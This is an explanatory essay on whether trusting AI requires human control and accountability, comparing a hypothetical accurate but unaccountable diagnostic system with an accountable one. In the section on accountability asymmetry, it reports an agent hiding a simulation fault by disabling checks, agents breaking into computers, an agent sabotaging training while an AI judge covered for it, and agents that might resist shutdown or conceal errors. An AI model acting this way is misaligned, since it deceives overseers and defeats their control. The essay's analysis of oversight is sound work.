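# Human control, accountability and reliability as grounds for trusting AI

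## What trust, reliability, control and accountability mean

AI systems read medical scans, rank job applicants and drive cars, and people disagree about what would justify relying on them. Some hold that a system deserves trust only if people keep control of it and someone is accountable for what it does, however well it performs. Others think a proven record of good performance is enough, or at least counts for more. The philosophers, lawyers, engineers and regulators in this dispute often use the same words to mean different things.

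Suppose a hospital has to decide which of two systems for diagnosing disease from scans deserves trust. System A is right 95% of the time, but nobody answers for its errors. System B is right 90% of the time, and a named doctor answers for each decision. Among a thousand patients, B would misdiagnose 100 and A only 50, but each patient B misdiagnosed could demand an explanation from the doctor responsible.

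The percentages give each system's reliability, which is how often it gives the right result under stated conditions. The conditions matter because, if only 5% of the patients have the disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 95% of the time but never finds a case. To compare A and B fairly, we assume that the hospital tested both on the same patients, that those patients resemble the ones it will treat, and that both systems have the same ratio of missed cases to false alarms.

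### Trust and reliance

Patients can rely on either system. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, without supposing that it owes anyone anything. Trust is reliance plus the expectation that the trusted party *ought* to do what it is relied on to do.

The philosopher Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trust from reliance with the example of a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who keep buying there because they have no choice still rely on the shop, perhaps counting on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away. But they no longer trust, which for Baier means relying on another person's good will, as distinct from that person's habits, fears or other motives. She wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down" when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours, who merely used his regular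 habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but would have had no complaint against him.

Later philosophers tended to forget the second half of that phrase. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many of them treat every breach of trust as a betrayal, which Baier did not do. The milder category is useful in the hospital. A doctor who signs B's report without opening the scan betrays the patient. A doctor who looks at the scan too hastily lets the patient down. A doctor who studies an ambiguous scan carefully and still misreads it has perhaps only disappointed the patient. With A, disappointment is the only reaction that fits the software itself. A patient may well feel betrayed by the hospital that installed it, but in that case the patient had trusted the hospital.

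Baier also held that trust is reasonable only if the person who trusts has good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. A diagnostic program is indifferent to its patients. By this standard, nobody could reasonably trust A, whatever its score, though they might reasonably rely on it.

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) sorts competing accounts of trust by what they add to reliance. Most add something that only an agent can supply, such as good will, a commitment or an obligation. Some newer accounts require less. For Nguyen, trust is reliance plus an unquestioning attitude, so people can trust a rope, and Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped checking whether he was on time. Nickel, writing about medical AI, takes a middle position. On this view, people trust a diagnostic tool if they give it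 discretion over something valuable and hold that it ought to serve its purpose, but its designer is to blame if it fails.

This disagreement is partly about the word "trust", but how people use the word has effects. *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, a 2026 paper on trust in AI as a moral relationship, warns that calling an artefact trustworthy draws trust away from the people behind it and can obscure their responsibility. Viehoff, by contrast, worries that if people may not speak of trusting a machine, they also lose a way of saying that they distrust it. Neither worry changes the facts about the two systems. Baier and Nguyen would disagree about whether a patient can trust system A, but they could still agree that nobody answers for it.

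People can also rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews with students and sessions in which they thought aloud while judging answers from AI systems and teaching staff. The students considered the staff more knowledgeable and experienced but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers discouraged them from approaching a person. ("Trust" here means something like belief that a source knows its subject, which is looser than Baier's sense.) Such interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they are a reason not to infer trust from usage figures.

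### Accountability

The named doctor adds accountability to B. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, but its definition transfers easily to AI. An actor is accountable to a forum, on this definition, if the actor must explain its conduct and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and consequences may follow for the actor. In the hospital, the doctor is the actor. The forum might be a medical disciplinary tribunal, one of Bovens's own examples, which tries to establish how far an individual physician met professional standards.

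Under this definition, publishing A's error rate every month makes the hospital transparent but not accountable, because no particular body has to examine the figures and nobody has to defend them. A doctor who is free to ignore complaints isn't accountable for them either, because she has no obligation to answer. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. Bovens avoided the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get redress for people. Accountability concerns past conduct, though people often act differently when they expect to be questioned later.

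The definition also shows that "nobody answers" in the example could mean two different things. It may mean that many people contributed to A's mistakes (the developers, the committee that bought the system, the technician who set its threshold) and no outsider can work out who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, and one remedy he describes is to hold the organisation itself to account as a single actor. The hospital could accept that role for A without changing the software. Or it may mean that nobody did anything wrong and it would be unfair to blame anyone, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. A new liability rule would give A's patients someone to sue, but it would still be unfair to blame whoever they sued.

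### Control

Bovens treats accountability as only one form of control, because orders, financial incentives and laws also direct conduct but don't by themselves oblige anyone to explain anything to a forum. Some authors equate accountability with control.

With AI, the word "control" has two further senses. Operational control is people's practical ability to monitor, correct, override or stop a system. Human oversight, which EU law requires for high-risk systems, assigns a person to do this. Moral control means that a system's behavior follows the moral reasons of people who can be held responsible for it. In the debate on autonomous weapons, its two components are called tracking and tracing. Any one of operational control, moral control and accountability can exist without the other two.

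Operational control can exist without accountability or defensible priorities. For example, a night-shift supervisor may be able to stop a machine that decides which patients a hospital sees first, but answer to no one for how she uses that power. The machine may also have learned to favour the patients who bring in the most money, a priority that nobody responsible for it would defend.

Suppose an engineer gives away a screening program that runs on people's own phones. She designed it to err on the side of caution, for the patients' sake. It does, and people could fairly blame her if it did not. But the program is under her moral control only, because she cannot recall or correct the copies, and no court, employer or professional body has standing to question her.

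A manufacturer can be accountable for a machine that no one controls. Even if no one supervises the machine or could have stopped it, and its learned behaviour does not follow anyone's moral reasons, the manufacturer may have to answer in court for every injury the machine causes, explain what happened and compensate the victims.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) distinguishes sanctioning a person from retraining a model, restricting its access or shutting it down. People know when they decide that a sanction could change their future, whereas a model has no career or standing to lose. Engineers may be the most likely to confuse operational control with accountability, because they do respond to failures by changing or restricting the model. DeBardeleben therefore separates alignment, which shapes the model's behaviour, from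 accountability, which acts on a human being, and from liability, which acts on the company that sells or deploys the system. He concludes that good evaluation results alone do not make a system trustworthy. His notion of trust is looser than Baier's, though, because he means willingness to delegate once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. In this sense, a hospital could come to trust A by limiting what A may do and making its decisions reviewable and reversible.

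### What causes trust, what warrants it, and what makes deployment acceptable

"Which deserves trust?" still combines three questions. The psychological question is what would make patients trust B more than A. The question of justification is what would make that trust well placed. The moral and political question is what would make it acceptable for the hospital to install either system, given everyone affected.

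The answers can differ. A doctor's name on the report may reassure patients even if she approves every report without reading it, so trust can have a cause without being warranted. Warranted trust can also serve a bad end. Baier noted that conspiracy and exploitation thrive on trust just as justice does, and gang members may have excellent grounds for trusting one another. In a remote clinic with no doctor, where the alternative to A is no diagnosis, installing A might be acceptable even though it gives patients nobody to trust.

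*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that lawmakers have mixed these questions too. It criticises the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which promised trustworthy AI but tested whether the risks were acceptable. The draft banned systems with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk systems onto the market after a conformity assessment, provided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Developers, who want to sell the product, would mostly make that judgement themselves. The draft would then label as trustworthy what developers had judged acceptable, in the hope that the public would trust the technology and use it more.

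Laux and colleagues doubted that this would work for two main reasons. First, researchers knew little about what causes people to trust AI, and none of the empirical studies in their review of trust in public-sector AI had participants from the EU. Second, trust can be manipulated. Assuring people that a human is in the decision loop may raise their trust even if that person has little or no effect on the outcome. Laux and colleagues wanted lawmakers to treat trustworthiness as something that institutions establish over time through controls, communication and accountability. They also insisted that someone must use the means of holding developers to account, because the existence of those means does not by itself justify trust.

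The final law kept much of the wording that they criticised. One purpose of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Recital 123 still presents a conformity assessment before marketing as the way to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. Article 9(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, still requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. But Article 9 also requires continuous risk management throughout a system's life, so the complaint that the law treats trustworthiness as something certified once, before sale, looks overstated. The Act also preserves some of the distinctions. Recital 27, in the text from the Council of the European Union, lists human oversight, technical robustness and accountability as separate principles of trustworthy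 AI, although accountability is the only one of its seven principles that it does not explain.

### Three meanings of "matters more"

People who prefer B often say that accountability matters more than reliability. They may mean any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The claim may be that accountability is a necessary condition, which rules out any system nobody answers for, however accurate it is. Reliability can still matter a great deal, since the most accurate of the remaining systems may be chosen. Surveys cannot prove the claim, because they show what people demand rather than what would justify their trust. One convincing counterexample would refute it. The claim could also become true merely by definition. If trust involves a party who ought to do what is expected, then trust in a system nobody answers for is misplaced almost automatically, and the substantive dispute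 is whether accountability is necessary for *reliance* to be reasonable, or for deployment to be acceptable.

The claim may instead be about how much accuracy patients would give up for accountability. Suppose a patient values a system at *r* for each percentage point of accuracy, plus *a* if someone answers for its decisions. System A, which is 95% accurate but has no one who answers for it, is then worth 95*r*. System B, which is 90% accurate and has someone who does, is worth 90*r* + *a*, so the patient prefers B whenever *a* is greater than 5*r*. The ratio *a*/*r* is the number of points of accuracy that the patient would give up to have someone answer. If it is 8, the patient prefers B. If A's accuracy rises to 99%, the gap becomes nine points and the patient prefers A, although the patient's values have not changed. Whether accountability "matters more" therefore depends on how far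 apart the available systems are in accuracy. Researchers can estimate such ratios by having people choose between described options whose features vary at random. The formula assumes that every point of accuracy is worth the same, which is doubtful because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 90% to 91% removes only a tenth of them.

The strongest claim is that accountability takes priority over any gain in performance, however large. This goes beyond treating accountability as a necessary condition, because it also ranks systems that all have someone to answer for them. Suppose a system C is right 99% of the time, and the hospital answers for it as an organisation but no individual doctor does. Someone who only requires accountability can choose C over B. Someone who gives accountability priority, and thinks that a named doctor provides more of it, has to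 stay with B and accept 90 more errors in every thousand patients. No experiment can establish this claim, because every experiment offers a finite gain and a larger one might change people's minds. Experiments can make the claim look implausible by widening the gap until most people switch. A defender could still reply that those people were wrong, but would need a moral argument to show it.

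## Arguments that trust needs someone who can answer for the system

A patient who turns down system A despite its higher score needs a reason, other than accuracy, to care whether somebody answers for a diagnosis. One argument starts from what trust is. Another starts from the damage machines do and the question of who should answer for it. The most recent, from August 2026, starts from the fact that people who misuse their authority can lose it, and know this before they act.

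### Motives and commitments

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. It wanted people to be able to trust the organisations that build and use AI, the social systems around it, and the technology itself. The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objected only to trust in the technology. His argument can be put as two premises and two conclusions:

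Premise 1: To trust someone is to expect them to act out of good will or a commitment towards you, not just to predict what they will do.

Premise 2: AI systems have neither good will nor commitments.

Conclusion: People can rely on AI systems, but any trust they place in them is misplaced.

Further conclusion: The proper objects of trust are the people and organisations behind the systems.

Ryan reaches the first premise by comparing three accounts of trust. On all three, the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. A patient can have this relation to diagnostic software. The rational account requires nothing more. It treats trust as a prediction made by weighing the pros and cons, so the other party's motives are irrelevant. On the affective account, the other party must also act out of good will, and partly because of the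 thought that someone is counting on it. On the normative account, it must have a commitment to the person who trusts, be able to understand that commitment, and be a fair target for blame if it breaks that commitment.

Diagnostic software could meet the rational account's standard for trust, so Ryan has to show that the account describes something other than trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can predict his behaviour and rely on it. If he started treating them badly again, they would be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they never believed he had decent motives. The rational account implies that they trusted him, which seems wrong.

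Ryan also uses Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should come to agree on how reliable somebody is, but needn't agree on whether to trust him. Parties to a peace treaty, for example, sometimes trust people whose record is poor. This shows that trust differs from a judgement of reliability, but not that trust is the better guide. For a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, it is hardly an advantage that trust can go beyond the evidence.

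Theories of trust that resemble the rational account often require motives as well. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that for Russell Hardin, who analyses trust in terms of interests, trusting people takes more than predicting what they will do. We must also believe that their interests include ours and that they have the right motivation. So the first premise is fairly secure as a description of trust between people.

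Ryan defends the second premise, which is about machines, separately for each account. He argues that an AI system cannot care that a patient is counting on it, because it feels nothing. He also argues that it would be unfair to blame the system. He discusses Herman Tavani's story about a future robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. Tavani felt let down but conceded that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no alternative.

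Philosophers can accept the first premise and still hesitate over the second. Karen Jones, whose affective account Ryan uses, left room for trusting some machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. Ryan also restricts his claim to narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks) because he considered general AI speculative. Software that can run a long research computation on its own is harder to call narrow. His reasons may well apply to it too, since having many abilities isn't the same as having good will, but that needs an argument he doesn't give.

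Others require less for something to count as an agent. Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal form of agency to AI. They compare AI to a Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door, so the key itself helps enforce the house rule that the door be locked. Durán and Pozzi (2025) discuss this view in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, and doubt that agency this thin can support the expectations that go with trust. Their doubt seems right, since nobody expects a badly cut key to explain why the door was left unlocked.

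A more direct objection is that people often talk about trusting objects. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that they mean it, and that some people really do trust a ladder to hold their weight. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust stiles, wooden bridges or the churned-up ground beside them. Runners will often have to step there anyway, so the advice is to pay close attention to the wood and mud while still relying on them. "Trust" must therefore mean more than reliance even here. Nguyen thinks the extra element is that one has stopped checking. He also thinks people can feel betrayed by the ground in an earthquake, much as they feel betrayed by their own shaking hands.

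Both uses of "trust" can be legitimate. Nguyen presents his as one form of trust among others and says he isn't trying to subject objects to moral criticism. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, argue that the case against trusting AI depends on two assumptions, one about how such trust relates to trust between people and the other about whether the word is meant literally. They say that if we reject either assumption, it makes sense to speak of trustworthy AI. If they are right, Ryan goes too far when he says that everyone who claims to trust an AI system is mistaken. But his point about motives still holds, because a doctor's decision to stop checking system A doesn't make anyone owe her an explanation.

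Nguyen poses a bigger problem for the further conclusion that trust really belongs with the people behind the product. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wonders how worn that rope is, not what its manufacturer intended. Similarly, a hospital could completely trust the company that built A and still need evidence that A works with its own scanners.

Ryan's argument about who should take the blame is stronger. Some philosophers hold that people can trust a whole network of humans and software, such as an online auction. Ryan replies that eBay users rely on the website and its algorithms, but trust the company to treat them fairly and to act against cheats. A passenger who gets bad service may reasonably resent the airline without resenting any particular member of the crew, and Ryan sees no reason why software should receive trust that the crew does not.

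Durán and Pozzi see a difficulty with treating all trust in AI as trust in its developers. Many systems learn and adapt, so it is unclear how far engineers can foresee a misdiagnosis that a patient would experience as a breach of trust. That could leave a responsibility gap. Ryan answers that if a car's driving software causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to shrug its "metaphorical shoulders" and point to the car's autonomy. This is a reason to hold the manufacturer accountable, but it doesn't prove that anyone at the company did something wrong.

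### Engineering for accountability

Joanna Bryson makes a similar claim about the word "trust" at the start of *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI* (2018), a blog post for the United Nations University. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises, and says that only other software could be a peer of AI. Her version is weaker than Ryan's. Patients trust doctors who know far more than they do, so peers don't need to be equals in knowledge. If a peer is anyone who can make and keep a promise, the claim comes close to the normative account.

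Bryson's main argument, which doesn't depend on a definition of trust, is that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system. People can find out how likely the system is to perform its task, and can build it so that the humans behind it answer for the damage it causes. The system cannot answer for the damage itself. Legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and she argues that nobody can at present build a system that such losses would deter as they deter humans. Therefore, either the manufacturer or whoever owns or operates the system must be accountable.

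Bryson rejects the common objection that AI is too complex for accountability. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, she argues, although the people who run them also learn and act on their own, and their brains are far harder to understand than any software that engineers deliberately build. Records of who did what and why make accountability possible. She wants developers to log who wrote which code, when and why, which software and data libraries they used, and on what hardware. They should also document their tests before release and monitor the system while it is in use.

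The comparison with banks is imperfect because an investigator can ask a banker for her reasons, while a log of a neural network's calculations might contain nothing that a patient would recognise as a reason. But Bryson's argument doesn't depend on finding one. Even if nobody can say why system A misread a scan, the hospital can still explain why it bought A, what tests it ran, who was watching the error rate and why they did or didn't intervene. People made those decisions, and a medical tribunal or a court could judge them.

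Bryson would also make companies liable unless they can prove that they took due care. This helps a patient who cannot inspect the software, because the company has to open its records or lose the case. But if the company proves that it was careful, the patient may receive a full explanation and no compensation. The company would still have been accountable in Bovens's sense. Compensating every victim would require a stricter liability rule than Bryson's.

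She is particularly worried about laws that would treat AI systems as legal persons. A shell company lets its owners place their obligations in an entity that has nothing to lose, and she writes that an AI legal person would be "the ultimate shell company". This is her strongest point about evading blame, because a change in the law could move liability away from people. Ryan makes a looser claim, that merely calling AI trustworthy lets its makers disavow responsibility for it. He is predicting how companies, courts and the public will react to a word, and he offers no case in which they reacted that way. A court could call a product trustworthy and still order the manufacturer to pay damages.

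### Accountability asymmetry

Bryson mentions deterrence to explain why punishing software would be pointless. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes deterrence central to his argument. He writes about AI agents, which operate tools and computers themselves instead of only giving advice. He wrote after agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's computers in July 2026.

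DeBardeleben argues that institutions rely on more than good character when they give people authority. They can also investigate misuse and take the authority away, and employees know this when deciding what to do. An AI agent has no career to lose, so this reason for giving a human operator authority doesn't apply to it. He calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

He illustrates it with a failed physics simulation. A laboratory assigns an agent to rescue the job, and the agent can read the error reports, change the settings and resubmit the simulation. Suppose the run failed because the simulated system was physically unstable, or because a quantity that should stay constant was slowly drifting. The agent could get the job to finish by adding artificial damping, by loosening the tolerance that sets how accurate a calculation must be, or by switching off the check that detected the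 drift. Any of these would complete the task but hide the problem the scientists needed to know about.

A computational scientist could cheat in the same way, but she would know that a colleague might find out and that this could damage her career. Better foresight wouldn't put the agent in her position. DeBardeleben points out that an agent might correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide the fault and still choose it, if the deployment rewards finished jobs strongly enough.

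This is why he distinguishes between alignment, accountability and liability. A laboratory could have a well-aligned agent, accountable scientists and excellent insurance and still have nothing to stop one bad change from going through. He adds a fourth concept, structural trust, by which he means setting up the work so that the agent has limited authority and people can review and reverse what it does.

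For the simulation, structural trust might mean that one program proposes a change and another examines it together with the diagnostic evidence. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval. The agent can run jobs only in a restricted space, and an auditor later searches the records for a pattern of weakened checks. The principle is that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. Running the same model twice isn't enough, since both copies would miss the same problems. DeBardeleben cites simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage.

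One objection is that the law already deals with this. People hold the manufacturer or operator of an autopilot or medical device responsible, not the device itself, and could do the same with AI agents. DeBardeleben accepts much of this and doesn't want to shift blame from companies to software. But the threat of a lawsuit doesn't by itself stop an agent from switching off a check. He argues that liability has to lead to preventive controls before the agent acts, or else it mostly determines who pays afterwards.

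This is sound engineering advice, though it understates the value of liability a little. Liability deters the managers who decide whether to deploy the agent, because they are people and know beforehand that the laboratory may have to pay. It should lead them to install good controls. If the laboratory is liable and its controls work, the agent still has nothing to lose, but it is no longer clear why that should matter to anyone.

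One can also question whether agents must lack a stake. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, argue that software agents could take part in accountability themselves. An agent that plans rationally would put more effort into goals it expects to be sanctioned for failing, and could point to mitigating circumstances when a failure wasn't its fault. The paper is a research agenda with initial sketches of solutions. DeBardeleben grants that something like this is possible in principle, but he thinks most current systems have no lasting preferences about their own future and that giving them any might be unwise. An agent that wanted to keep its position could resist being shut down or conceal its mistakes, as people sometimes do.

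### Is deterrence only a means to reliability?

The argument from deterrence has a deeper problem. What an operator has to lose presumably matters because people with something to lose behave better. If so, how well the operator behaves is what matters, and that can be measured.

Suppose that, in trials that closely resemble the real work, scientists who could lose their jobs conceal a fault in 2 of every 100 failed simulations, and an agent does so in 1 of every 100. The scientists' rate already includes any benefit from the threat of dismissal, so preferring them because only they can be dismissed would count that benefit twice. DeBardeleben comes close to conceding this when he describes the governance of AI agents as a problem of infrastructure reliability and accepts that many AI systems will outperform many humans.

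He could reply that trials only cover situations somebody thought of. A scientist's fear of being found out stays with her in situations that nobody tested, and perhaps no tester imagined that an agent would switch off that particular check. This is a good reason to be cautious about the figure of 1 in 100, especially if the agent can do damage that is hard to undo. But the objection is still about reliability, in conditions that the trials left out, and a long record across varied and unexpected situations would weaken it.

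Deterrence also does nothing to prevent many kinds of error. It can discourage shortcuts and carelessness, but a doctor who has studied an ambiguous scan for twenty minutes won't read it any better because her licence is at stake. The threat can even make people worse at their jobs. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who argue that people who expect to justify themselves pay more attention to irrelevant factors and become more wary of change.

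Ryan's example of the sexist employer is a problem for DeBardeleben. The employer behaves well because he fears sanctions, which an AI agent cannot do according to DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry. On Ryan's account, the employer's staff only rely on him. So even if an agent could fear dismissal, that alone would give nobody a reason to trust it in the stricter sense. Both arguments favour having a human who answers for the system, but they can't simply be combined, because Ryan looks for good will or commitment while DeBardeleben looks for a motive that would work on someone who had neither.

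A sufficiently reliable system would remove the need for accountability as a deterrent, but accountability has other purposes. The literature that Cranefield and Oren review also values it because it limits power, helps organisations learn from their mistakes, obliges people to explain themselves, and leads to remedies such as correction, compensation or a guarantee that the failure won't happen again. Learning from mistakes, like deterrence, is largely a way of becoming more reliable, but people can owe explanations and remedies to the person who was harmed. A system that is right 99% of the time still misdiagnoses ten patients in a thousand. Greater accuracy would reduce that number, but it wouldn't give the patients who are still misdiagnosed an explanation or a remedy.

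This defence of accountability doesn't require the system making the decision to have anything to lose. If a hospital's software makes a harmful decision, the hospital can explain what happened, apologise, compensate the patient and change its procedures, even though the software can do none of these things.

### Who has to answer

None of the three arguments requires a person to approve each decision. For Ryan, the trusted party may be a company, as it is for users of an auction site who have never heard of any of its engineers. Bryson would be satisfied with a manufacturer or operator that keeps proper records and has to defend them. DeBardeleben wants approval for sensitive actions, but says it can come from a person or an independent system. DeBardeleben also says that a program that only summarises logs may need very little control of this kind.

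The hospital could therefore meet their demands and still use system A if it accepted responsibility for A's errors, kept records of how it chose and tested A, assigned someone to monitor A's performance, and answered to a tribunal or court that could impose consequences. This arrangement fits the view in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026), which describes trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental part, rather than of the artefact alone.

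The arguments also don't settle how much accuracy the hospital should give up if it can't have both accuracy and accountability. They are a reason to reject A while nobody answers for it, but once the hospital does, they are no reason to prefer B, which makes more errors. Someone who still insists on a doctor signing every diagnosis has to show that the doctor would catch A's mistakes, or that there is something wrong with leaving such a decision to a machine even when it decides correctly and an institution answers for it.

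## Meaningful human control and the weapons debate

A hospital that is accountable for system A may still face a responsibility gap. If it tested and monitored A carefully, nobody may deserve blame for a misdiagnosis. Philosophers first worried about such gaps in machines that learn. Some then applied the idea to weapons, where it is much harder to accept that nobody could be guilty of an unlawful killing. The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons.

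### Machines that keep learning

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described and someone gets hurt, the operator is responsible, because she knew what to expect and chose to run it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

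If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, no manual can list everything it will do. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error how people move around the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it couldn't have predicted this wait, and occasional errors are part of how the lifts learn. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the wait. Society can either do without such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

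Another of Matthias's examples is close to system A. It is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. False alarms do real harm to healthy people, but they are less dangerous than missed cancers. He says that having an expert check each diagnosis is no solution, because a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the program.

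In a footnote, he also dismisses the idea that a good record would settle the matter. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that figure doesn't rule out errors or establish who is responsible for them.

The footnote is right, but Matthias is too quick to infer that if nobody could have predicted an error, nobody had enough control to be responsible for it. A drug company can't predict which patient will react badly to a pill, but people still blame it if it tested the pill carelessly or hid the risk. Matthias accepts something similar when he says that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers. So there is a responsibility gap only when everyone tested, warned and supervised as well as anyone could fairly expect, and the machine did harm anyway. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through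 taxes and insurance, but it is less clear that insurance is an adequate response to harm that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system understands the situation and has reasons for attacking, perhaps that prisoners would take too many resources to guard, so the bombing is not a targeting error. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the charge when there is no pilot, and rejects all three.

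The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have told the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And if the weapon learns, its choices may depend more on its experience than on its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts that comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets. He thinks the officer's orders influence such a weapon without determining what it does, and the less they determine its actions, the less fair it is to punish the officer for them.

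The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it could be responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity, or make us feel we owed the machine something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

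Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough to be responsible for killing. He says unreliability isn't the problem, because a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

The elimination matters only if somebody has to be responsible, and Sparrow gives two reasons for thinking so. First, if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, we disrespect them by treating them like vermin, and their families have no one to tell them why they died. Second, armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. Sparrow accepts that the occasional accident is nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. He concludes that using them is unfair either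 to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

The step about the commander is the weakest. It depends on a sense of "choosing" that means more than unpredictability but less than moral responsibility, and Sparrow admits that this sense remains somewhat mysterious. He applies the argument to future systems and says that the weapons that existed when he wrote were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Someone who thinks the same of today's weapons can accept his whole argument and still hold the commander responsible.

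The obvious precaution is to have a person approve every attack. Sparrow thinks this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but that armies would be under pressure to give it up. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link between weapon and operator, and a weapon that needs approval may lose to a fully autonomous one. Even with approval, responsibility may be unclear. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked "enemy" relies on the software that chose the icon, and Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the software was wrong.

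### Tracking and tracing

By 2015 the weapons policy organisation Article 36 had proposed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force and so remain morally responsible for it. The phrase won wide support before anyone had worked out what engineers would have to do to ensure such control.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what such control requires. In their sense, a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on isn't in control, and neither is someone who can steer a system but doesn't know what it can do. They borrow a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see that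 someone in the street needs his help and still be unable to go outside, so his behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive a condition for control from each half of the theory.

The condition they call tracking is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They explain "respond" with Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose that a weapon reports whether children are near the target. For it to track their presence, two things must be true:

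- If children were there, it would report them.
- If no children were there, it would not report any.

Both must also hold in circumstances other than the actual ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

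Tracking is therefore partly a matter of reliability, and somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough. A high test score doesn't establish that a system is reliable. The wolf classifier, for example, scored perfectly on new pictures as long as the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't.

Their other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. With machines, responsibility may trace back to a different person. If a pilot couldn't have known that a cockpit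 system would prevent him from avoiding a collision, the responsibility may lie with the system's designer.

### The operator who presses "approve"

In a hypothetical case, an army uses software to find enemy supply trucks in drone video. The software draws a red box around a truck, and an operator has ten seconds to press "approve" or "reject". The commander wants to destroy ammunition and would never knowingly attack a truck carrying food to civilians. In the training videos, though, military trucks nearly always drove at night without lights, so the software has learned to pick out trucks that do that. One night the drivers of an aid convoy switch off their lights for fear of an air attack. The software draws a box around the first truck, the operator presses "approve", and a missile kills the driver.

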